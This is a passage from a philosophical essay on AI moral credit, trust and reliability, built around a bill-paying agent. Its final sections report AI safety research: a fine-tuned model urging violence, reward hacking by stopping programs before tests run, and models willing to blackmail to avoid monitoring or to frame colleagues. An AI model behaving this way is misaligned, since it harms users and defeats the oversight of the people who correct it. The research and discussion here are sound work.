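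In a similar test, Keshet points out that a model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and justify breaking them in another, and thinks the model cannot reconcile the two. But a student in a debating club also argues both sides on request, so the conflicting answers alone don't show this. A more revealing test would be to show the model both answers and see whether it could say which promises should give way, and then apply that answer consistently to new cases.

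Credit may not require much understanding of this kind. Roscoe, the good listener, can't explain why he pauses when he does. Sliwa makes credit depend on moral knowledge, but also denies that moral understanding requires the ability to put it into words.

### Being conscious

A mental state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is with pain. Several philosophers think that moral agency requires such experience. Kenneth Himma argues that deliberation and understanding depend on it. Carissa Véliz calls algorithms "moral zombies". According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of her argument, acting for reasons requires desires of one's own, and an algorithm can't form a desire to help someone in distress because it has no experience of its own to compare with theirs.

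In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) rejects the requirement that a moral agent have experiences. Semler grants that a moral agent needs access consciousness, meaning that information is available to it for purposes such as memory and reasoning. But the mental states that produce action often have no feel. A traveller packs her passport because she believes Switzerland is a country, though there is nothing it is like to have that belief. A teacher may want a marker pen, or intend to raise her arm, without any particular sensation. One could object that these are all states of conscious people, and that something with no experiences might be incapable of them. Semler's best reply is that the leading theories explain belief, desire and intention by what they represent or do, neither of which seems to require experience.

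Philosophers disagree along similar lines about people. Neil Levy holds that only access consciousness matters for moral responsibility, and *Equal Rights for Zombies?* (Madva, 2019) disputes this. Robison thinks that Huck would deserve no credit if he had helped Jim in a trance, cut off from everything morally important about the situation. But Robison otherwise requires little awareness, and thinks quite minimal sensory cues can be enough if the agent's values explain the response.

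Current AI agents seem to have something like access consciousness, since what they read in one message can affect many later decisions. Nobody knows whether they have experiences. Gudmunsen argues that consciousness can't be a condition of moral agency, because people ascribe moral agency competently without knowing whether non-human agents are conscious. But a concept can have conditions that are very hard to check. If credit requires having experiences, we may be unable to tell whether the woman's agent deserves credit, even with a complete record of its conduct and a full account of how it makes decisions.

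### Answering for what one does

To hold someone responsible is to treat them as able to justify what they did, accept criticism and do better. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, argues that this requires commitment to the relevant norms. Complying with a norm without commitment to it is "mere conformance" and not praiseworthy. Someone who breaks a norm can still be committed to it, provided they can recognise the failure and try to correct it.

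Fleig-Goldstein thinks that looking for such commitments inside an AI system will remain infeasible for the foreseeable future, and proposes a behavioural test instead. A system is committed to an aim if it keeps pursuing that aim as well as its resources allow, changing its method when those resources change. For example, if the woman's agent had half as much time to check each bank statement, it should concentrate on the entries where a mistake would matter most. A habit of good behaviour is therefore not enough to pass the test. But an agent committed only to looking honest would also adapt, by concentrating on the entries that someone was likely to inspect. The test can distinguish these agents only when looking honest and being honest require different actions.

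Current systems partly meet this condition. They can acknowledge and correct a mistake, but they usually lose the lesson when the conversation ends unless they keep notes or their developer retrains them. There are practical reasons to want systems that meet the condition more fully. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that useful military robots would have to interpret and respond to human blame, because they will sometimes make mistakes.

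Credit probably doesn't depend on being able to answer for one's actions, though. A young child who comforts a crying friend may be unable to justify what she did, and Isserow wants a theory of moral worth to allow that children can earn credit. The ability is a more plausible condition for blame, since it seems unfair to blame someone who can't understand the complaint.

### Credit for designers and trainers

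The people who made an AI system may deserve credit for making it, whatever the system itself deserves. The theories of moral worth apply to them as they do to anyone else. The developer of the rule-following agent deserves credit if she wrote its rule because suppliers have a claim to their own money, but not if she only wanted to satisfy a regulator.

However, her credit is for writing the rule, and she has never heard of this particular £270. Semler makes a similar point about blame. Camilla, an executive, lets an AI system decide which of two employees to dismiss, and it wrongly picks Fabiana. Camilla may have wronged Fabiana by handing over the decision. But Fabiana's main complaint is that the wrong person lost her job, and Semler argues that no moral agent made that choice. If the same is true of praise, nobody may deserve credit for reporting the woman's refund. Purves and colleagues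 call this a "merit gap", and think it much less serious than having nobody to blame when a weapon kills the wrong person. That seems right, since the money matters more to the supplier than having someone to thank.

A maker's credit does not pass to the thing she makes. A sound bridge reflects well on its engineer but earns no credit itself. If the claim-weighing agent deserves credit, it is because of what moves it to act. Its trainers' credit need not replace its own. Parents may deserve credit for raising an honest child, who also deserves credit for her honesty, and neither's credit reduces the other's.

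Gudmunsen argues that designed systems generally lack the autonomy that responsibility requires, which is a reason to doubt that AI systems are like children in this respect. On such a view, it matters how an agent came by its values. If a neuroscientist made a miser generous overnight, many people would be reluctant to praise the miser for his first donation. Gudmunsen thinks some kinds of design might avoid this problem, but that the most promising way to create artificial moral agents is to let them evolve. Isserow's requirement that only the motives behind an action bear on its moral worth suggests instead that the origin of those motives is irrelevant.

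Training by reward falls between writing an agent's values and letting them evolve, since trainers may not know which values they are strengthening. The less they decide what the model will care about, the weaker Gudmunsen's objection becomes. But they can then claim less credit if the model turns out to be honest.

### Why reliance is a separate question

In Semler's example, the AI system chooses as accurately and reliably as Camilla's assistant manager would, and can justify its choices equally well. Semler still thinks Camilla would be wrong to use it, because a moral agent ought to make such a decision. Even if Semler is right, Camilla can rely on the system to make the right choice. An AI system might be more dependable than anyone in her office even if it could never deserve credit.

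Being able to earn credit would not show that a system is reliable, either. Nearly every adult human, including careless bookkeepers and Ronnie the gangster, meets all five conditions for earning it.

Some evidence bears on both questions. If a model gives up correct answers whenever a user objects, that is a reason to doubt that it has beliefs and a reason not to rely on it. But even if a philosopher could explain how such a model has beliefs, the woman would still be unwise to let it reply to a fraudster.

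## Can an AI system be trusted, or only relied on?

An executive like Camilla may be content to rely on an AI system, but European policymakers have asked for AI that is also trustworthy. In 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission published ethics guidelines for "trustworthy AI". The EU's 2024 AI Act includes promoting human-centric and trustworthy AI among its purposes. *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) lists the guidelines' four principles as respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The guidelines turn these into seven practical requirements, including human oversight, technical robustness, privacy and accountability.

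Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the expert group, called its guiding idea "conceptual nonsense" because, he argued, only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He was accusing the group of a category mistake, like giving a colour to a number. If he is right, the woman can say that she shouldn't rely on a careless agent, but not that it is untrustworthy.

### Ryan's argument

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, objects to the guidelines' demand that the technology itself be trustworthy, and not just the people and organisations behind it. The argument goes roughly as follows:

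1. When one person trusts another to do something, she is confident that he will do it, believes he is competent, and is vulnerable to what he does. He must also be able to betray her, and she must expect him to act from goodwill or from a commitment to her.
2. A theory that leaves out betrayal and motive, and treats trust as a prediction, describes only reliance.
3. AI can meet the conditions of confidence, competence and vulnerability.
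4. AI can't act from goodwill, because it feels nothing and so nothing matters to it.
5. AI can't betray anyone or have a commitment to them, because it isn't morally responsible for what it does.
6. People can therefore rely on AI but can't trust it, and policymakers should speak of "reliable AI" instead.

The claim that trust is more than prediction is easy to accept. Ryan points out that people make peace treaties with those who have broken their trust before, so trust can go beyond what someone's record supports. The claim about betrayal is harder to assess. Ryan borrows an example from Herman Tavani, who imagines that he needs to get his wife to hospital, but his robot chauffeur won't drive through a red light or let him take the wheel. Tavani feels let down but concedes that the robot hasn't betrayed him, because its programming left it no freedom to do otherwise. But a human chauffeur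 who refused out of concern for the passengers' safety wouldn't clearly have betrayed Tavani either, so the example does little to show that machines are different.

The claim about goodwill assumes that caring about something requires feeling, which functionalists deny. Ryan also describes a machine's emotional reactions as programmed in advance, but nobody writes a language model's responses in advance. Some theories of trust don't require goodwill at all. Jones dropped it from her account, and Hawley requires only that the trusted party have a commitment and meet it. To rule out trust in machines on Hawley's theory, Ryan would need to show that machines can't have commitments.

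Here Ryan relies on two different claims about responsibility, that AI lacks the capacity for it and that treating AI as responsible would excuse its makers, as when a carmaker denies responsibility for a crash because the car made its own decision. The second claim is a good reason to hold carmakers responsible, but it doesn't show that nothing else could be. A hospital has to answer for its nurses' mistakes, and the nurses are responsible for them too. Similarly, a regulator could call an AI agent trustworthy and still fine its developer when the agent loses someone's savings.

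Ryan limits the argument to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, because more general systems were still speculative in 2020. The woman's agent reads letters, argues with suppliers and moves money, so it doesn't fit that description well. It may still be incapable of feeling or responsibility, but that now needs a separate argument.

### Responding to trust

Al (2023), in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, reaches a similar conclusion by asking what trust is for. Al draws on Jones and Thomas Simpson, who both explain the concept of trust by the need it meets. Depending on others makes people vulnerable, but trusting them can reduce this vulnerability if they respond to that trust. When a woman lets her bookkeeper know that she is counting on him, she gives him another reason not to let her down, whereas telling a calculator the same thing has no effect.

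Al concludes that we should judge trust in AI by the standard of trust between people, because trust serves its purpose only when the one trusted can respond to it. On this view, we can trust animals and institutions because they can respond to trust, but we can't trust narrow AI, which Al argues can't. We should therefore trust those who can respond to trust and whom we can hold responsible.

It is less clear that a present-day AI agent can't respond. Suppose the woman writes to hers, "I've stopped opening my bills, so I'm counting on you." The message becomes part of the model's input, and the agent may well start to check every payment twice. But Jones requires the trusted party to treat someone's dependence as a reason, and Trifonov paid attention to the officer's dependence only because he saw how to profit from it. The reward-trained agent might treat the woman's message as a sign that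 nobody will notice a mistake, or it might take more care only because careful work for anxious users had scored well in training. Al has therefore identified a plausible condition for trust, but whether a given agent meets it depends on how the agent works, not simply on whether it is a machine.

The proposal to trust the people behind the machine has wide support. Ryan says eBay buyers rely on the website and algorithms but trust the company to deal with fraud. In *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) criticise the EU framework for treating trust as something developers can build into a system and certify. They see trust as a relationship between people, which AI only mediates. Their account draws on Ubuntu, an African philosophy on which people become persons through relationships with others. They want developers to work with communities over many years. On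 this view, designers who encourage overreliance on an assistant fail to treat its users with respect and honesty. People who have suffered surveillance or discrimination may also have good reason to distrust a system that meets every formal requirement.

Fei Song suggests that we can trust a network of people and machines if the people are trustworthy and the machines are reliable. Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, object that such a network may treat some group unjustly even if everyone in it means well and every machine works. Another difficulty is that nobody at the company decides what to do when a stranger's wages land in the woman's account. The developers can respond to their customers' dependence in general, such as by adding a second check on large payments, but the agent has to decide what to do about the wages. Even if the woman trusts the company, she still needs to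 know whether the agent is any good, just as a client who trusts a firm of accountants needs to know this about the trainee it sends her.

### Obligations that come from functions

Kelp and Simion think that an AI system can be trustworthy without goodwill, feelings or moral credit. They define trustworthiness as a disposition to meet one's obligations. A machine has obligations because it has a function, just as a heart ought to beat at a certain rate because its function is to pump blood. An AI system is maximally trustworthy at a task if it has the strongest possible disposition to meet its function-based obligations to do that task. The closer it comes to this, the more trustworthy it is, and the context determines how close it must come to count as trustworthy.

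A function can come from a designer's intentions or from a history of success that explains why things of that kind still exist. The difference matters when a design is bad. Suppose a developer builds a cancer-detection program that ignores the most common tumours. The program works as its designer intended. But hospitals have such programs because they find tumours, so it fails to do what it ought to do. Kelp and Simion hold that obligations from this history override those from the design.

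Song objects that machines can't betray us. Kelp and Simion reply that trust differs from reliance in the kind of expectation involved. We may predict that Hawley's colleague will bring too much lunch, but we aren't entitled to think that he should. We are entitled to think that a machine should work, so we can trust it, and perhaps it can betray us. They add that people say they trust their own well-kept car and distrust a neighbour's old one, and that anyone whose theory implies that all these people are mistaken has to explain why. But this evidence is weak, because people use "trust" and "rely on" almost interchangeably. Zanotti and colleagues note that it is natural to say that you trust your scales or rely on your cardiologist.

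Kelp and Simion also argue that we need a theory on which AI can be trustworthy, because patients may refuse to use programs that detect some cancers better than doctors do. This is a good reason to want patients to accept accurate diagnoses, but it doesn't show that accepting them would amount to trust.

Dong-yong Choi denies that having a function creates an obligation. Kelp and Simion reply that he has misread them. On their view, a thing ought to fulfil its function only when it is working normally in normal conditions, so a satnav that nobody installs violates no obligation by failing to guide anyone. This clarifies what the obligations are, but it doesn't address the more basic worry that they may not be owed to anyone. A heart that stops has failed to do what hearts should do, but it hasn't wronged anybody. When one person trusts another, the trusted person's obligation is usually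 owed to the person who trusts them.

J. Adam Carter objects to Kelp and Simion's view using the example of YouTube's recommender system, whose function is to keep people watching. He argues that they face a dilemma about which functions create obligations. If only functions that involve representing the world create them, such as making a diagnosis, then the recommender is neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy, which seems wrong. If all functions do, the recommender could be perfectly trustworthy while spreading conspiracy theories.

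Kelp and Simion accept that all functions count, but deny that the result is absurd. The recommender may be trustworthy at keeping people watching but not at preventing conspiracy theories, which isn't its function. They compare it to a trustworthy gang member who promptly carries out a killing when his boss orders it. In their view, moral norms determine whether and how we should use the recommender but don't affect how trustworthy it is.

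Rune Nyrup suggests instead that when an AI system plays a human-like role in a social practice, it takes on obligations from the norms that ought to govern that practice. Kelp and Simion reply that machines have also replaced people in factories, and nobody thinks a factory machine is subject to moral norms. But a machine that presses car doors has taken over only a worker's movements, while an agent that writes to suppliers in someone's name has also taken over decisions about what to disclose and whose money it is. Nyrup's proposal is therefore more plausible for the woman's agent than for a factory machine.

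If the agent's function is only to pay the woman's bills and protect her balance, it breaches no obligation by saying nothing about the £270 refund. Its history might add an obligation to be honest if customers tend to abandon dishonest agents. But if customers preferred agents that quietly kept such refunds, and these were the products that survived, keeping quiet would become part of the agent's function and make it more trustworthy. Kelp and Simion can accept this, as they accept that a gang member can be trustworthy. The supplier could still complain that the agent was dishonest, but not that it had failed in any obligation relevant to its trustworthiness.

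### Trust as not checking

Other philosophers have looked for an account of trust that doesn't require the trusted party to be an agent. C. Thi Nguyen thinks that to trust something is to rely on it without questioning whether it will do what we need. A climber can trust a rope in this sense, and most of us trust the ground. The woman begins to trust her AI agent when she stops opening the bills to check whether it has paid them.

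Nguyen's theory implies that Kant's neighbours trusted him once they stopped checking whether he was on time, which Baier denied. It loses her distinction between counting on someone's habits and counting on his goodwill, but it draws another useful one, between what we check and what we don't. We could choose between the theories by asking which concept is more useful. Baier's helps us work out whom we can appeal to or resent, while Nguyen's helps us decide where to direct our attention, which matters as much with software as with people.

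Distrust provides another argument for extending the concept of trust to machines. If trust in machines is a category mistake, so is distrust, and people can only decline to rely on them. That leaves little to say to someone whose bank makes her use a system she suspects of working against her. Ryan could reply that she should distrust the bank, but she might think the bank is honest and has bought a system that nobody there understands.

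The wider concept of trust is risky because people may apply it to machines and still expect the goodwill that trust between people involves. Ryan calls this misplaced trust. Someone who understood Nguyen's theory would not make this mistake, but few users of AI agents have read any philosophy of trust.

Nguyen's theory describes the attitude of trusting, so it doesn't by itself specify when that attitude is well-grounded. The natural answer is that the woman's trust is well-grounded if her agent will keep working well when she isn't checking. The agent's responsiveness to moral reasons would then matter to her trust only to the extent that it helped the agent work well.

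### A separate kind of trust for AI

Zanotti and colleagues propose two notions of trust, one for people and one for AI. In both, the truster is vulnerable and can't be sure of the outcome, and the trusted party needs to be more than reliable. With people, the additional requirement may be a motive or a moral obligation, while with AI it is a set of ethical features such as fairness, transparency and respect for the user's autonomy.

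They arrive at this view by asking what calling AI "trustworthy" adds to calling it accurate. Some programs match or outperform doctors at recognising skin cancer in tests. But some have done much worse on dark skin, and it is practically impossible to reconstruct how the programs reach their results. A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy would miss both problems.

The proposal avoids Metzinger's charge, since a program can be fair without having motives. But the skin cancer example is not ideal, because a program that misses tumours on dark skin is simply unreliable for those patients. A better example might be a bill-paying agent that pays large companies at once and leaves a self-employed plumber waiting until the last permitted day. It could be completely reliable for the woman and still be unfair to the plumber. The developer could correct this with a rule that treats all creditors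 alike, without the agent needing to care about the plumber. An agent could therefore have the ethical element that Zanotti and colleagues add to reliability without responding to any moral reasons.

### Trustworthiness as keeping a contract

Some computer scientists understand trust in an AI system as the expectation that it will keep to a particular contract, meaning a stated standard of behaviour. On this view, a system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep to it. The woman's contract might require her agent to pay each bill by its due date, report any overpayment, never mention her health, and ask her before sending more than £200 to anyone new. As in Hawley's theory, motives don't matter. But people make their own commitments, whereas a developer or regulator writes the contract for a machine.

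An explicit contract states what the woman is trusting the agent to do, and a tester can check whether the agent does it. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ferrario, 2025) similarly defines a system's trustworthiness by the capabilities it must maintain to work correctly in its context, and uses that definition to say when a retrained system is still the same system. It is the same only if it has the same technical function, must meet the same criteria of trustworthiness, and meets them at compatible levels. If an update makes the woman's agent careless with other people's money, as supposed earlier, then on Ferrario's view it may no longer be the same system, and its two years of faultless accounts would be evidence about the earlier system.

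But no list of terms covers everything. The contract above doesn't mention a stranger's wages, and Baier thought that trust matters most where people have discretion. The developer could cover the wages by adding a general term, such as "deal honestly with other people's money", but the agent could keep to that term only by recognising that the money belonged to someone else and acting accordingly. A sufficiently general contract may therefore require the agent to respond to at least some moral reasons, even though it doesn't mention the agent's motives.

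### Is reliability enough?

*Quasi-Metacognitive Machines* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2024) argues that people don't need trustworthy AI. On its account, trusting someone means expecting them to do the right thing for the right reasons. AI can't yet do this because it neither understands moral norms nor feels bound by them. The paper also argues that giving AI this ability wouldn't help much.

Dorsch and Deroy's main example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which child welfare services use when someone reports that a child may be at risk. The tool gives the case a score out of 20. A high enough score makes an investigation mandatory, and in other cases a human screener decides whether to investigate. The screener has to judge when to believe the score. Dorsch and Deroy imagine replacing the tool with a morally perfect person who gives a score instead. The screener would be no better at telling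 accurate scores from inaccurate ones, because a person can have good character without knowing which facts predict neglect. A machine with emotions wouldn't help either. If the screener learned that fear had led the machine to give a score of 15, she would still have to find out what it was afraid of.

Dorsch and Deroy argue that the tool should communicate its reliability, which they define as consistent competence, including in relevant situations that haven't arisen. The screener should treat a score of 18 differently if the tool is 80% confident in it than if it is 20% confident. The tool should also explain its confidence, for example by showing that it would fall if a parent had no recent drug charges. They cite experiments in which people who saw such figures became better at judging when to rely on an AI system.

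One of the measures they recommend is less suitable than it looks. The F1-score combines precision, the share of a system's alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of real problems that it catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the woman's agent flags 100 payments as mistakes, 90 of them correctly, and there were 120 mistakes in all. Its precision is 0.9, its recall is 0.75, and its F1-score is about 0.82. The F1-score is useful to someone choosing between two agents, but it is the same for every payment, so the woman can't tell from it whether to believe the agent about a particular payment. For that she needs an accurate estimate, for each payment, of how likely the agent is to be right.

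If the agent writes these estimates itself, she also has to know whether they are honest. Dorsch and Deroy observe that someone can be a competent liar. The screening tool's confidence is calculated, but an agent that writes its own reports could overstate how sure it is, for instance because confident reports scored well in training. Communicating reliability is enough only if it is done truthfully, and truthfulness is one of the things people usually trust each other for.

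Dorsch and Deroy limit their claim to systems that support human decisions and have learned from data with known right answers. They say trust remains useful among people because it can make up for a missing track record. For example, you might let your partner cut your hair even though they have never cut anyone's, because you know they care how you would feel about a careless job and will do their best. They think that AI doesn't need such trust, because developers can test it on its task, and that using it without the required training would be bad engineering and probably unethical.

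The woman's agent doesn't fit this picture well. There are plenty of data on whether a payment matches a bill, but people buy general-purpose agents partly to handle things that nobody has tested. Dorsch and Deroy could tell her to let the agent act only on the kinds of task for which it has good figures, and to decide the rest herself. That is sensible, but she would lose much of what she wanted from an agent. If she ignores the advice, she is in the same position as the person having the haircut. Even in that case, the partner's good character matters because it roughly predicts how the haircut will turn out. Dorsch and Deroy's argument therefore supports the view that moral reasons matter for trust only as far as they make good conduct more likely.

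### The institutional account

In *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence (Extended Abstract)*, Purves, Sturm and Madock reject both reserving trustworthiness for full moral agents and reducing it to reliability, and look for a position between the two. Their 2024 account is modelled on trust in institutions. On this account, a trustworthy AI system must be competent at its task, be responsive to the morally salient facts about the decision, and publicly provide evidence of both. Responsiveness is therefore part of what makes the system trustworthy, not just a sign that it will perform well.

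Purves now wants AI to respond to moral facts, although he was one of the philosophers who argued in 2015 that machines never act for reasons. The newer account treats an AI system as a complex that spans a larger institution, and the people in that institution can respond to moral reasons even if the program can't.

The account applies only to decisions about whether someone qualifies for a benefit or harm, such as a loan or a prison sentence. Its defenders think that AI systems that make no such decisions can be neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy. Taken strictly, this excludes an agent that pays household bills. That limit is awkward, because deciding whether a stranger has a right to the woman's money is not very different from deciding whether an applicant has a right to a benefit. The table extends the account to her agent and compares it with the view that communicating reliability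 is enough.

| What happens | What the agent must do if reliability is enough | What it must do on the institutional account |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier refunds £300 instead of £30 | Spot such errors consistently, and tell the woman how sure it is | Spot the error, and treat the supplier's claim as relevant to what it does next |
| The supplier says she can keep the money | Interpret the letter correctly | Let the matter drop, because the supplier has given up its claim |
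| A fraudster asks her to return a refund that never existed | Warn her that the request is probably false | Tell real claims from false ones, since a false claim gives her no reason to pay |
| A stranger's wages arrive, and nobody has tested the agent on such a case | Leave the decision to her | Recognise that the money has an owner, or pass the case to people who will |

The agent must also meet the condition about public evidence, which no single decision can satisfy. If its developer kept all the test results secret, the agent would not be trustworthy on this account, however well it treated everyone. This condition makes more sense for institutions than for friends, since most people who depend on a court or a bank will never know its staff well enough to judge them in any other way. Among friends, it may seem odd to make evidence of trustworthiness part of trustworthiness, because we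 don't call a modest friend untrustworthy for hiding her good deeds. Jones's ideal of rich trustworthiness, however, makes a similar demand of individuals.

The most important word in the account is "responsive", which can mean two things. In the weaker sense, a system is responsive if its decisions change whenever the morally salient facts change, whatever brings this about. In the stronger sense, it must change its decisions because those facts matter morally. The weaker sense is easier for a machine to satisfy, but it brings the account closer to the theories its defenders wanted to avoid, since a system that always adjusts correctly to the facts is simply very reliable. The stronger sense keeps the account distinct from those theories, but it requires something in the system to act for moral reasons.

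Treating the institution as part of the system may solve this problem. The woman's rule-following agent could belong to a responsive institution if its developer read suppliers' complaints and rewrote the rules whenever following them led to injustice. But people take time to respond, so the first stranger whose wages went into the wrong account might have to wait for the money until someone at the company had read the complaint and written a new rule.

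## Does responding to reasons make an AI system more reliable?

The instrumental argument for building AI systems that respond to moral reasons is that rules and training examples cover only the situations somebody foresaw. The facts that make an action right can turn up anywhere, so an agent that tracks those facts should act well even in cases nobody foresaw. If an agent could recognize that a stranger's wages belong to the stranger, for example, it would not have to wait for a developer to write a new rule. The argument turns Kant's worry about contingent motives into a prediction about future conduct.

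Responding to reasons may not make an AI system more reliable. A system that judges cases on their merits can misjudge some, including ordinary ones that a simple rule would have handled correctly. Whether it is more reliable overall depends on how often it meets unfamiliar cases and how well it handles them.

### How common must unfamiliar cases be?

Some invented figures show how the trade-off works. Suppose a rule-bound system makes mistakes in 0.1% of familiar cases and 30% of unfamiliar ones, while a reasons-responsive system makes mistakes in 1% of both. If u is the share of cases that are unfamiliar, their overall error rates are:

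Rule-bound: 0.001 × (1 − u) + 0.30 × u

Reasons-responsive: 0.01

The two systems have the same error rate when u = 0.009 ÷ 0.299, or about 3%. If all mistakes are equally serious, the rule-bound system is safer below that point and the reasons-responsive system is safer above it. In 1,000 decisions of which 10 are unfamiliar, the rule-bound system makes about 4 mistakes and the reasons-responsive system makes 10. If 100 are unfamiliar, the rule-bound system makes about 31 and the other still makes 10.

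Mistakes rarely do equal harm. Paying a bill a day late is a nuisance, but spending a stranger's wages could leave that person unable to pay rent. If a mistake in an unfamiliar case does ten times as much harm as one in a familiar case, the break-even point falls to about 0.3%.

The example also assumes that the reasons-responsive system does as well in unfamiliar cases as in familiar ones. If it went wrong in 10% of unfamiliar cases, the break-even point would rise to about 4%, and if it went wrong in 30% of them, it would never be the safer choice. The example also assumes that the rule-bound system has to decide every case alone. If it could recognise unfamiliar cases and pass them to the woman, it would avoid most of its mistakes but would have to interrupt her. But a stranger's wages can look much like a large refund on a bank statement, so a system may apply the wrong rule without detecting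 that the case is unfamiliar.

### An agent built around reasons

Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built a simple agent that derives its obligations from reasons. It lives in a simulated world seven squares wide and seven high, where it has to carry a parcel across a narrow bridge. People walk about in this world. Some fall into the water and will drown unless the agent pulls them out, and the agent may push someone in if it walks into them on the bridge. At each step, the agent does the following:

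1. It receives a list of the morally relevant facts, such as that someone is in the water.
2. It applies its rules, each of which links one of these facts to an obligation. If someone is in the water, it must rescue them. If someone is on the bridge, it must not push them off.
3. It checks whether any single move would satisfy all its obligations. If none would, it follows the one it has learned to rank higher, or picks at random if it has learned no ranking.
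4. If it has to rescue someone, a neural network trained only for rescues takes control. Otherwise a delivery network steers, and a third network blocks any move that seems likely to push someone in.
5. A "moral judge" reviews the move. If the judge objects, it names the obligation that the agent neglected and the fact that gave rise to it. The agent adds this rule to its list and ranks it above the ones it had acted on.

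In these tests, a program acted as the judge and taught the agent to put rescues first, though Dargasz hopes that people will one day take that role. For comparison, Dargasz trained a second agent in a more usual way, with a single reward that combined points for deliveries and rescues with penalties for pushing people. The table gives the results of 1,000 test runs in each setting. Rescues are counted out of the runs in which someone ended up in the water.

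| Setting | Reason-based agent | Reward-trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| One bridge, as in training | 631 rescues in 631 runs, 44 pushes | 874 rescues in 874 runs, no pushes |
| Two bridges, as in training | 536 rescues in 537 runs, 17 pushes | 877 rescues in 877 runs, no pushes |
| Two bridges, with people falling in at a new place | 99 rescues in 396 runs, no pushes | 61 rescues in 791 runs, 7 pushes |

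In familiar settings, the reward-trained agent did better. It had learned that it had time to let someone step off the bridge before going to the rescue. It had also learned where people fell in and waited there, whereas the reason-based agent often finished its delivery before anyone fell. All 44 of the reason-based agent's pushes came in the 44 runs where its two obligations conflicted, because it put rescues first and never considered waiting.

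Both agents did badly when people began to fall in at a new place, though the reason-based agent rescued people in 25% of the relevant runs and the other in only 8%. The reason-based agent correctly concluded that it had to rescue someone, but it walked to the old place because its rescue skill had not carried over to the new case. To correct this, Dargasz had to retrain only the rescue network, while the other agent needed completely new training.

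The reason-based agent did worse after another change. Dargasz trained both agents in a world where someone permanently blocked the left bridge, then moved that person to the right bridge. The reason-based agent pushed people in 438 times in 1,000 runs, because its third network had learned to treat only the left bridge as dangerous. The reward-trained agent did so 195 times, though it completed fewer than half its deliveries.

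Dargasz also argues that the reason-based agent has "moral robustness", meaning that its conduct changes significantly only when something morally significant changes. A reward-trained agent might suddenly change its priorities because the risk of drowning rose from 10% to 11% per step. The reason-based agent never would, but only because it ignores probabilities altogether. Dargasz tested it from a position where hurrying to a rescue meant running into someone on the bridge, with a 50% chance of knocking them into the water. When the risk of drowning was 30% per step, the agent saved the drowning person in 413 of 1,000 runs and pushed the other person into the water in 450. Dargasz accepts that such an agent should in principle be able to consider the likely results of its actions.

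The agent is also less responsive to reasons than its name suggests. The simulation specifies which facts matter, and the agent's rules stay fixed until the judge objects. It would pull someone enjoying a swim out of the water as promptly as someone drowning. In that respect it resembles the woman's rule-following agent, except that its rules refer to the right facts. The tests mainly show that an agent is easier to correct when one part decides what it ought to do and other parts work out how to do it.

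### The same conduct with a different explanation

Although nobody gives a language model a list of the morally relevant facts, researchers can train two models to do the same thing for different apparent reasons, then compare how they behave in other situations.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a narrow set of examples. In these examples, users asked for programming help, and the assistant gave them code with security flaws without telling them. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick cash and telling users to electrocute themselves. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. A model is misaligned when it behaves in ways that conflict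 with what its developers intended, and here the misalignment had spread far beyond the training examples.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on examples in which the user asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the wider misconduct did not appear in these models. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that they still wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the original examples. The original examples show the assistant harming someone who trusts it, while the teaching examples show it helping a teacher. This difference affected how the models behaved outside coding, but a test that only counted security flaws would have missed it.

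This supports the instrumental argument, but later experiments weaken that support. *Inoculation Prompting* reports that a small fraction of a teaching-trained model's answers were misaligned when its instructions included the sentence "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity". In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found significant misalignment in GPT-4.1 after the same training when the questions they asked contained cues from the training examples.

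Similar cues had this effect in their other experiments. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a set of recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to their standard questions, including one from a user who was bored on a road trip. When the user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples contained insecure code and the rest were ordinary helpful conversations. Fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to standard questions were misaligned, but 22.3% were when the researchers told it to answer in a template that looked like code.

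A request for a particular format is not a reason to recommend violence. These models behaved well on standard questions, but their good conduct depended on a morally irrelevant feature of the situation. Responsiveness to moral reasons should prevent this kind of weakness.

Researchers disagree about why emergent misalignment happens. Domingues and colleagues describe three kinds of explanation. Training may strengthen a misaligned character that the model had already learned to imitate, the model may pick up the intention that the examples imply, or the cause may lie in the training process itself. Only the second comes close to the claim that models learn the reasons for what they do. Domingues and colleagues also warn that misalignment rates depend heavily on the questions, the AI system that grades the answers, and the threshold for misconduct. Percentages are therefore best compared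 within a single study. The team tested eight models on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misconduct, and found that models with almost the same overall rate could misbehave in quite different ways.

### Permission to cheat

Models trained by reward often find ways to score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model might pass a programming test by making the program stop before the test runs. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that models that learn to do this can become misaligned more widely. They also reported that inoculation prompting, which tells a model during training that such cheating is acceptable, largely prevents the wider misalignment.

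In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3, an openly available model. They gave it 103 programming problems, altered the tests so that correct solutions would fail them, and included hints about how to cheat. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. Jose and Stastny then scored each model on ten measures of misalignment, including whether it would frame a colleague for misconduct or use blackmail to stop the company from installing a system to monitor it. Compared with models that had never learned to cheat, those that had learned to cheat without permission scored much worse, and those that had cheated with permission scored about the same.

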